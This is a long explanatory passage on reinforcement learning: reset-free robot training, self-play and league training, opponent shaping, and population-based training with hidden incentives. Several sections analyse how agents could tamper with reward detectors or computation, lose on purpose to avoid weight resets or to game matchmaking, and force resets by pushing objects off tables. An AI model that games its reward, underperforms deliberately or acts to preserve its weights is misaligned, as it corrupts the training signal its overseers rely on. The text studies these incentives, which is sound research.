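Newer work starts from vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. These models already have some skill at manipulation. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this skill makes resets less important by fine-tuning two such models with PPO on 16 simulated pick-and-place tasks. Each attempt lasted 80 steps. OpenVLA reached 65 percent success when the scene was reset for every attempt, 37 percent with a reset every 320 steps, and 0 percent with a reset every 2,560. SpatialVLA reached 65, 25 and 2 percent on the same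 schedules. Between resets, objects drifted apart and eventually out of reach, so the models no longer received any reward to learn from.

The most effective remedy was a simple rule that restored the scene whenever an object had left the table or the arm's reach. It raised SpatialVLA's success at the longest interval from 14 to 64 percent. However, the rule reads object positions directly from the simulator, which a real robot can't do. Training the model to do its own resets, in the spirit of *Leave no Trace*, worked no better than periodic resets alone. The extra task was as hard to learn as the original one, and the robot could still get stuck while learning it.

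Wu and colleagues also found the robustness that EARL had reported. With a quarter as many resets, SpatialVLA did worse on average during training but better on new scenes where objects touched or overlapped (64.3 percent against 55.2 percent).

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) varies the risk of irreversible failure. If the risk of entering an inescapable state at step t is εₜ, the probability of avoiding such a state for t steps is the product (1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁)…(1 − εₜ₋₁). With a constant risk of one in 10,000, an agent has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding such a state for 1,000 steps and about a 0.005 percent chance for 100,000. In the paper's simulated tabletop task, the share of reset-free runs that ended with the object irretrievable rose from 10 to 95 percent as the goal moved closer to the table's edge. For agents with resets, the share stayed at zero.

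The paper concludes that reset-free agents inevitably get trapped if they can't avoid the hazard completely. This is true if the risk stays above some fixed level, because the probability of survival then goes to zero. But an agent that learns to lower its risk fast enough has a positive probability of surviving indefinitely. In the same tests, one method, which plans with a learned model of the world, was often trapped while exploring and then found a safe route past the hazard.

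The strongest of these recent results for physical robots is in *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its system, FIND, chooses tasks that suit the current scene instead of trying to restore it. A general vision-language model identifies which of eight tasks are possible and picks one at random, favouring those with low recent success. The tasks form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. The robot's main network stays frozen, while a small second network learns corrections to the robot's movements. Over five runs, average success, as judged by people, rose from 55 to 71.9 percent. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to step in 30 times, mostly because an object had landed in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

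Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured the overhead of such practice on a cheap home-built arm with two policies, one placing a cube in a tray and the other taking it out. In a ten-minute pilot, failed attempts used 56 percent of the time the policies were running. The placing policy had worked when run alone, but in the loop it failed all five times because each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped. Moving the arm to a fixed pose between attempts solved this. In CRONOS, the same step raised SpatialVLA's success by 25 percentage points when the scene was reset every 320 steps, but by only 10 points when it was reset every 2,560. Telrandhe and Sharma's policies were both frozen, and their comparison after the pilot covered only 51 minutes, so their results measure overhead and are not evidence about learning.

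Their proposed scheduler is more unusual because it would be rewarded for its effect on the policies' weights. It would choose each practice task and receive as reward the measured improvement in the policies, minus a penalty for time, wear and human help. FIND aims for the same benefit with a fixed rule that favours weak tasks, so no part of it learns to choose good practice.

### What the robot can affect

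Without resets, the consequences of a robot's actions last, but training doesn't always attribute them to the policy that caused them. With one policy and one value function, losing an object reduces later rewards, and training attributes that drop to the action that lost it, within the limit set by discounting. This attribution is weaker in methods that divide the work among several policies. In Gupta and colleagues' system, the pickup policy trains only on the reward for picking up, so if it leaves the object at an angle that makes the flip difficult, only the flipping policy's reward falls. The forward policy in *Leave no Trace* likewise receives no less reward for making a mess, though early aborts stop it from making the worst ones.

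The robot's behavior partly determines when an episode resets. In *Leave no Trace*, repeated failures trigger a hard reset, and under the best rule in CRONOS, an object on the floor does too. Success in CRONOS is highest just after a reset, and the training objective includes the rewards that follow one, so a policy might gain by pushing a badly placed object off the table to get a fresh scene. Telrandhe and Sharma propose a penalty for human help, which would discourage this, though a high penalty would also keep a stuck robot from asking for help.

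The other operations stay where they were for the Atari player. FIND's policy outputs eight numbers, which set the gripper's position, angle and opening, and it cannot use them to access the workstation where θ is stored. Data collection and learning run on that workstation in separate threads. If the robot gets more than 2,000 steps ahead of the learner, it finishes its current attempt and waits.

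A robot can, however, damage its body. In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's simulations, a four-legged robot that overworks its motors permanently locks its leg joints. Such experience could teach a policy that its motors are fragile, but it contains nothing about the computer that runs the policy, which works as well after the damage as before. Gupta and colleagues note that a broken joint on real hardware is quick to repair, and training then continues.

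Reward is the least secure of the three. In FIND it comes from the vision-language model, which compares photographs taken before and after each attempt. The model agreed with human labels on all 100 test pairs. The robot can't reach the model, but it arranges the scene in the photographs. Telrandhe and Sharma had to correct their detector because a cube held in the air above the tray could register as a cube inside it. If they had trained a policy on the uncorrected detector, the policy could have earned full reward by holding the cube there. That would still count as supplying data, but an arm that knocked the camera out of place would change the reward computation itself.

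## Self-play and league training

The wall in Breakout and the cup on the robot's table don't learn, though they may be hard to predict. In self-play, the opponent's moves come from the network being trained or an earlier copy of it, so each gradient update can change the environment the agent trains in next.

The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. To choose a move, the program searches through possible continuations, using the same network to propose moves for both sides and evaluate the resulting positions. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays complete games against itself. The trainer then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. A better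 network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better games to learn from.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes how AlphaZero used one design to learn Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and beat the strongest programs in those games, AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish and Elmo. The weights did not carry over from one game to another, and the book notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. In chess, AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

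### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a system trained to play it. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Random exploration would almost never produce a working strategy, so the researchers first trained a network to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning started from that network's weights, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and no discounting.

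When the latest agents only play each other, they can cycle through the same strategies. If strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, an agent can switch from one to the next indefinitely, each time forgetting how to beat the strategies it met before. An older remedy, fictitious self-play, makes the agent play all its past versions equally often, but this wastes many games on opponents it beats almost every time.

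AlphaStar's training program therefore saves copies of its agents as "players" with frozen weights, and favours the players that an agent tends to lose to. Learning agent A meets frozen player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

The sum runs over all candidate players C, and f is usually f(x) = (1 − x)ᵏ, where a larger k favours hard opponents more strongly. Suppose k is 2 and the agent beats three candidates in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games. Then f is 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays these candidates in about 1, 28 and 71 percent of its games. It never plays a candidate that it always beats, because f is 0. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the program instead uses f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength.

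The league trained three types of agent, divided equally among the game's three playable races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Purpose | Play well against everyone | Find weaknesses in the main agents | Find weaknesses in the whole league |
| Opponents | Current main agents and frozen players | Current main agents and their frozen copies | Frozen players |
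| When a copy joins the league | At regular intervals | After beating all three main agents in over 70 percent of games, or at a time limit | After beating every player in over 70 percent of games, or at a time limit |
| Reset of the agent's own weights | Never | After every copy | With 25 percent probability after a copy |

A main agent played 35 percent of its games against current main agents and 50 percent against past players drawn by the formula. The remaining 15 percent were against past main exploiters and old main players that it could no longer beat.

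Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, and the league produced almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues then tested the main agents on the game's official matchmaking service. The agents reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. The networks that had only imitated people averaged 3,699, above 84 percent. The final agents played anonymously and for just 30 games with each race, so these ratings don't show how AlphaStar would do against people who could study it for weaknesses.

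Smaller experiments on one map, with one race, measured what the exploiters contributed. The main agents reached an internal rating of 1,540 on their own, 1,693 with main exploiters, and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. Plain self-play rated almost as high as the mixture of self-play and frozen players (1,519 against 1,540) but forgot more. Its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mixture. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters specific goals, which made them better at finding weaknesses.

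### Saved weights as opponents

In league training, a checkpoint saved on day 20 can determine whether an agent wins a game on day 40, because the saved network plays as the opponent. The transition probabilities of the agent's MDP therefore depend on which weights the training system has loaded for the opponent, whereas in Breakout the checkpoint files had no effect on the game.

A league agent still can't choose, alter or save a checkpoint. Its actions are game commands, and a separate layer limits it to 22 of them every five seconds. A central coordinator, which is an ordinary program, estimates win rates, arranges matches and resets the exploiters. The agents' results influence these decisions, but the coordinator processes the results, so checkpointing remains out of the agents' reach in the sense used for Breakout.

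The exploiters' weights are less permanent than the Atari player's. When the coordinator resets an exploiter, it replaces the weights with those of the imitation-trained network, which erases everything the exploiter learned through reinforcement learning. Once a main exploiter beats all three main agents often enough, the system saves a copy and resets the original. An exploiter that valued its current weights would therefore have a reason to lose on purpose, at least until the time limit, when the reset happens anyway. Training does not create this reason, because the reward is the result of each match and the reset does not reduce it.

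The matchmaking formula also lets an agent's results change which opponents it faces later, an effect that training does not credit. Suppose k is 2 and there are two frozen players, a weak one that the agent can always beat and a strong one that it beats 20 percent of the time. If the agent always tries to win, the formula never selects the weak player, and the agent wins 20 percent of its games. If it deliberately loses half its games against the weak player, f is 0.25 for the weak player and 0.64 for the strong one, and its overall win rate rises to (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.2) / 0.89, or about 28 percent. The policy gradient discourages this, because losing on purpose lowers the return of that game and the easier schedule only comes later. An outer loop that selected agents by their overall win rate might favour it.

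Playing against copies of itself also gives an agent some reason to model them. If it recognises an opponent's habits, it can predict the next attack and earn more reward in the game. But the agent does equally well if it represents the copy as a familiar opponent, without connecting those habits to itself.

### An opponent that is still learning

A frozen player is an ordinary, if complicated, part of the environment. An opponent that is still learning changes the problem from one episode to the next. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, describes this as instability in the boundary between agent and world. If the other agent, or peer, follows policy π₂ᵉ in episode e, the first agent faces an MDP with the transition probabilities

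Pₑ(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · π₂ᵉ(a₂ | s)

where the sum runs over the peer's actions a₂. The rewards average over a₂ in the same way. Each update to the peer's policy therefore creates a new decision process, although the rules of the game stay the same.

A partner's learning can make an agent's earlier learning obsolete. Malenfant defines an invariant core as the longest sequences of steps that every successful run contains in the same order, though other steps may come between them. In a task with a locked door, every success might include finding the key, reaching the door and opening it. If a partner learns to fetch the key without help, the agent can succeed without finding it, and that step drops out of the core.

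Malenfant measures the drift by adding up the largest change in the transition probabilities and the largest change in the rewards from each episode to the next. This total measures how much the problem changes, but not how much of the core survives, because a small change can remove a step from the core and a large one may leave it intact. Malenfant supports the argument with proof sketches rather than experiments.

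In self-play with a single network, the update that changes the agent also changes its opponent. In the derivation of the policy gradient, the transition probabilities dropped out because they did not depend on θ. But if the opponent uses the same weights, Pₑ contains π(a₂ | s; θ), which does depend on θ. Trainers leave out the resulting gradient term and treat the opponent's weights as fixed, even though they are the agent's own.

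When a network plays against itself in a zero-sum game like chess, training has to leave out the part of the gradient that comes from the opponent's dependence on the shared parameters θ. One player's gain is the other's loss, so if the network takes each side equally often, its average result is zero whatever θ is. The complete gradient is therefore also zero, and the network would learn nothing from it.

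### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The missing term can do harm in games where both players could gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p and its copy with probability q. The agent's expected payoff is

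V(p, q) = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

With q fixed, the derivative with respect to p is −1 − q. This is negative for every q, so each update makes cooperation less likely, and training moves towards constant defection. If the trainer instead set q = p before differentiating, the payoff would be −p² + 3p + 1 and its derivative would be 3 − 2p, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1. The payoff would rise from 1 for a network that always defects to 3 for one that always cooperates.

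A single update shows how the two calculations differ. Suppose p and q both start at 0.5, which gives a payoff of 2.25. The trainer lowers p to 0.4, which raises the payoff against the old copy to 2.40. When the copy receives the new weights, q also falls to 0.4, and the payoff drops to 2.04. At the next update, defecting more again appears to raise the payoff, but the copy's change again more than cancels the gain. In Malenfant's measure, the first update adds 0.4 to the drift, because the reward for defecting falls from 3 to 2.6 when the copy becomes less cooperative.

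The correct derivative depends on the opponent. If the opponent is a frozen checkpoint, q is fixed and defecting earns a higher reward. If the opponent always runs the agent's current weights, changing p also changes q. Ordinary training uses −1 − q, the derivative with q held fixed, in both cases.

### Newcomblike environments

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) develops a more general theory of such problems. It defines a Newcomblike decision process as an MDP in which the next state and the reward can depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. One example is a cautious self-driving car. On any given day, careful driving may prevent accidents while adding little travel time. But once other drivers know that cars of this type always give way, they cut in front, and journeys take longer.

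The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in decision theory in which someone has predicted a player's choice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains it as a conflict between two principles, dominance and maximising expected utility. The player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Whatever is already in the opaque box, taking both yields $1,000 more, but players whom the predictor expects to take only the opaque box end up richer.

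In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy and fills the opaque box with probability x, where x is the agent's probability of taking only that box. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent one is worth 5. For any fixed x, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the opaque one. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5x, so the best policy is to always take only the opaque box.

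Bell and colleagues studied value-based agents, which estimate the return Q(s, a) from each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such an agent's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the final policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given that the agent has that policy. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, so an agent that keeps exploring can't settle on the best policy, which is to take one box.

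In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when the two players are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing policy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so a value-based agent that keeps trying both actions can't converge to cooperation against its copy. If it stops exploring early, it may keep cooperating because it never learns that defection yields a higher reward against a fixed opponent.

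The theory leaves open that ordinary learning can do well when the environment depends on the policy. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based agents learn to choose randomly with equal probabilities, which is optimal. But when Bell and colleagues had the opponent use the agent's own policy, with rewards of −10 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win, one type of agent kept switching between moves in ever longer cycles. They suspect that such agents cannot converge in this game, but have not proved it.

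Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods to future work. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the policy gradient also leads to defection, because the derivative is −1 − q.

### Learning with the opponent's next update in view

Training can also take account of how an opponent learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA for short, for two agents with separate weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other agent as static. A LOLA agent instead considers its return after the opponent's next update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner with step size η, so that Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. For a small step,

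V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁

Since the opponent learns from games against the agent, Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. Differentiating through it gives the LOLA update, where δ is the agent's own step size:

Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The term δ ∇₁V₁ is the naive update. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how the agent's return changes with the opponent's weights, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the opponent's learning direction changes with the agent's weights. Their product favours behaviour that teaches the opponent to act in the agent's interest.

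LOLA does not produce cooperation in a single round of the dilemma. With the payoffs used above, the opponent's return is 1 − q + 4p − pq. Its gradient with respect to q is −1 − p, so the opponent gains more from defecting when the agent is more cooperative. The derivative of that gradient with respect to p is −1, and the agent's return rises with q at the rate 4 − p. The term LOLA adds is therefore proportional to −(4 − p), which is negative, so LOLA moves the agent to defection faster than naive learning does. The agent can steer the opponent toward cooperation only if it can respond to the opponent's earlier moves.

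Foerster and colleagues therefore tested a repeated version. In each round, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table gives the average reward per round when gradients are computed exactly.

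| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive against naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA against naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA against LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the opening round and then copies the other player's last move. At the end of 50 training runs, the probability of playing this strategy was 81 percent for LOLA agents and 20.8 percent for naive ones. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from play, the probability for LOLA agents fell to 66.4 percent. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that expected its opponent to use LOLA, but it gained nothing, scoring −1.17 against a LOLA agent's −1.14.

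LOLA also worked with neural networks in the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins, and taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins of either colour, while LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80 percent of the time. This share fell to about 60 percent when each agent had to infer the other's weights from the other's behaviour.

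One weakness of LOLA is that it assumes a naive opponent, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to much the same cause, and restores the term for the dependence of ∇₂V₁ on θ₁, which Foerster and colleagues had dropped from the derivative.

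Unlike the training of the Atari player and the robots, LOLA gives an agent credit for its effect on a gradient update, but the update is to the opponent's weights, and the agent influences it only through its play. The trainer calculates this credit using the opponent's weights, or an estimate of them, which the policy does not receive as input. LOLA's objective accounts only for the opponent's update, so it leaves out the effect of the agent's actions on its own next weights.

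### Language models that play themselves

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to language models. One model plays both sides of three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. At each turn, the model receives its role and the state of the game, then writes some reasoning and a move. At the end, player 0 receives a reward R₀ of 1, 0 or −1, and player 1 receives R₁ = −R₀.

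SPIRAL's trainer uses the REINFORCE gradient for both roles at once. It multiplies the gradient for player 0's text by R₀ and the gradient for player 1's text by −R₀, although both texts come from the same weights. If it differentiated player 0's expected reward through the whole game, it would multiply both by R₀, and the model would learn to lose as player 1. SPIRAL therefore treats the other role as fixed, which makes the training useful in a zero-sum game.

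Some roles have an advantage, such as the first player in tic-tac-toe, so Liu and colleagues subtract from each reward a running average for that game and role. Without these baselines, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps. With them, 400 steps of play on the three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0 to 44.5 percent on eight reasoning benchmarks. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score to only 39.7 percent. The gain from play depended on the starting model and was just 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

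In SPIRAL, people choose the games, whereas in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) the model sets its own tasks. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. As solver, it has to work out a missing part, which can be the output, an input that would produce it, or the program. The interpreter checks the answer, and the solver receives a reward of 1 if it is correct. Training on these tasks raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general model with seven billion weights and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since both models had already learned from large amounts of human text.

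Zhao and colleagues want to reward the proposer for how much the model would improve by training on a task. That would give an action credit for its effect on the agent's own next weights, which was the term missing in Breakout. They instead use a rough substitute based on the current weights. The solver attempts each task several times, and r̄ is its success rate. The proposer's reward is 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise. A task solved in one of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, and one solved in half of them gives 0.5. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver still sometimes solves, although Zhao and colleagues say that it rewards moderate difficulty most.

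The proposer's reward is higher when the solver, which has the same weights, fails more often. If the trainer added the two rewards with equal weight and differentiated the sum through the solver's success rate r̄, they would cancel, because (1 − r̄) + r̄ is 1 for any r̄ between 0 and 1. Training would do almost nothing to improve the solver. The trainer avoids this by treating the proposer's reward as a fixed number that applies only to the text of the proposal.

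Absolute Zero also widens what an agent can do while it trains. Unlike a joystick movement, a Python program can open, change or delete a file. The interpreter that runs the model's programs also checks the solver's answers, so those programs could tamper with the reward computation unless engineers restrict what they are allowed to do.

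## Population-based training and other outer loops

In the two-episode Breakout example, a policy gradient favoured action A over action B because B's benefit came only after the next update. That result assumed that nothing compared whole training runs with each other. Some pipelines make such comparisons with an outer loop, a second process that runs on top of ordinary training (the inner loop) and uses its results to determine which weights are kept or how they change.

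### How population-based training works

At DeepMind, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced an outer loop for tuning hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the step size. The best settings often change during a run, and finding them by repeated runs is slow. Population-based training, or PBT, instead trains many learners at once and adjusts the settings as they go. In its most common form for reinforcement learning, it works as follows:

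1. Each learner starts with its own weights and hyperparameters and trains by gradient descent.
2. After an interval of one to ten million steps of play, the program ranks the learner against the others by its reward in its last ten episodes.
3. If the learner is in the bottom 20 percent, the program overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random learner from the top 20 percent.
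4. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random, and training resumes.
5. At the end, the program returns the weights with the highest score.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with a random search that used the same number of learners. On 15 levels of a three-dimensional maze game, PBT with 40 learners raised the best agent's average score from 93 to 106 percent of human performance. On four Atari games, PBT with 80 learners raised it from 147 to 181 percent. Copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters helped less than copying both. Copying weights helps partly because when one agent discovers something useful by luck, the program soon spreads its weights to others.

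PBT can rank learners by a different quantity from the one gradient descent optimises, which adds a second training signal. For a translation model, Jaderberg and colleagues ranked learners by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually cannot optimise directly. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version for large clusters, in which a central controller hands out short stretches of training. Li, Dalibard and colleagues used it to train WaveNet, which generates human speech.

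Unlike the pipelines for the Atari player and the robots, the copying step erases one learner's weights because another learner scored better. A learner affects this step only through its score, which the program is supposed to use, so it cannot interfere with the step itself. But the step credits effects that the gradient ignores. Suppose the program ranks two learners after the second episode of the Breakout example. The learner that chose B scores 2, the one that chose A scores 1, and the program copies the weights of the first over the second. The copy inherits the tendency to choose B unless updates between that choice and the copying have removed it.

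### Incentives that training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports experiments on whether this extra credit changes what learners do. Carlsmith's dilemma about giving reward to the next day's agent comes from these experiments.

An auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs. Performative prediction, where a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts, is closely related. If engineers train a crash predictor on summer roads and winter brings snow, the inputs shift, but the predictor did not cause it. A collision alarm does cause a shift, because drivers who hear it avoid crashes, as intended. Krueger and colleagues were concerned with cases like a news recommender that improves its accuracy by making its users easier to predict.

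Krueger and colleagues distinguish three properties of an incentive. It is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because its network is too small or its training too short, so they designed tests simple enough to rule this out.

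Hiding an incentive does not reward the opposite behaviour. For example, hiding a recommender's incentive to change its users' interests does not give it an incentive to keep those interests the same. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this to rewarding the recommender for preserving interests, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

### A dilemma against one's past self

In the main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

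| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2.

The agent observes nothing, not even its previous action. Its policy is a single number, θ, which a logistic function converts into a probability p of defecting. REINFORCE trains it with a discount factor of 0, so only the present reward counts. Let q be the probability that the previous action was a defection. The expected reward is then

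p/2 − q

With q fixed, the derivative of the average reward with respect to p is 1/2, so each update makes defection more likely on average. But a policy that stays the same has q = p, so its average reward is −p/2, which rises as defection becomes rarer. The derivative changes sign for the same reason as in the dilemma against a copy, except that here the copy moved one step earlier.

The designers set the discount factor to 0 because they want a myopic agent, one that responds only to the present reward. An agent therefore passes by defecting and fails by mostly cooperating. Agents trained with plain REINFORCE almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added PBT to tune the step size, ranking the learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. Many agents learned to cooperate, although the rewards and the inner loop's discount factor were unchanged. Failures were more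 common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying, and with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner.

A companion test used supervised learning. The learner predicts two random numbers with a mean of 0, so its best guess for both is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the whole variance of the first number on the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to guess above 0.5, but learners in large populations under PBT often did.

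### The longer horizon

Krueger and colleagues propose that PBT reveals the incentive in at least two ways. The simpler one is that PBT covers more time than the inner loop. The reward on the last step of an interval depends on what the agent did on the step before, so the ranking penalises an earlier defection that the gradient did not penalise.

To test this explanation separately, they replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE loop, which adjusted the policy to increase the sum of the last T rewards. Over T steps from the same starting state, an agent that always defects gains T/2 from its defections, compared with one that always cooperates, and loses T − 1 through their effects on later steps. It therefore does better when T is 1, equally well when T is 2, and worse when T is larger. In the experiments, this outer loop produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

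PBT, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when the ranking uses a single reward. A longer horizon can't explain that.

### The correlation between policy and state

The other explanation is that an agent's current policy is correlated with the state it inherited from its own past. An agent that is likely to cooperate now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to start from the better state. The gradient compares two actions in the same state, but PBT compares learners that each start from a state produced by their own earlier actions. If their policies have changed little, q is close to p for each learner, and PBT ranks them by roughly −p/2.

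An appendix to the paper illustrates this with five agents that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. PBT copies the best agent over the worst after every step, with no inner loop. Krueger and colleagues follow two rounds and describe the pattern as a repeating cycle, but if the example continues under the same rules, the defectors die out. The table shows each agent's action and reward. Agents keep their own environments when their weights change, and ties do not affect the outcome.

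| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 over 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 over 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2 |
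| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | No effect |

A defector benefits once from the good state that a cooperator left. After that, it starts every round from the bad state it created, and its score falls below the cooperators'.

The correlation can have this effect without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also trained agents by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, which reduces the estimate for each action to an average of past rewards. With their settings, the agent takes the action with the higher average 95 percent of the time and the other action 5 percent of the time. In three of the five runs they plot, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

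The averages can mislead the agent, as the following example, which is not from the paper, illustrates. Suppose the agent spends one long period mostly defecting and another, equally long, mostly cooperating, and plays greedily 95 percent of the time in both. In the defecting period, the previous action was a defection 95 percent of the time, so a new defection earns 0.95 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.45 on average. The other entries are calculated the same way.

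| Period | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly defecting | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| Mostly cooperating | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Both, pooled | −0.405 | −0.095 |

Within each period, defecting is worth 0.5 more than cooperating. But 95 percent of the defections come from the bad period and 95 percent of the cooperative actions from the good one, so the pooled averages make cooperating look better. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

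In the failed runs, the two averages stayed close together, at about −0.07, which fits the same mechanism. While the agent cooperates, its occasional defections usually earn 1/2, which raises the average for defecting until the agent switches. Repeated defections then earn −1/2 each and pull that average back down. Agents that passed the test ended with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, close to the table's values for a defecting period.

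The Q-learning failures occurred only when Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an artificial memory of defecting and receiving −1/2, and started it in the state that follows cooperation. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. Even with it, only 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, though the cooperation lasted in runs of 50,000 steps.

None of these agents needs a self-model to cooperate with its future self. The REINFORCE agent has one parameter and no inputs, so it can't represent a future self or the copying process. The outer loop preserves values of θ that happen to do well over time.

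### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates leaves a good state for the next learner, which competes with it for a place in the population. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner revisits a copy before the next round.

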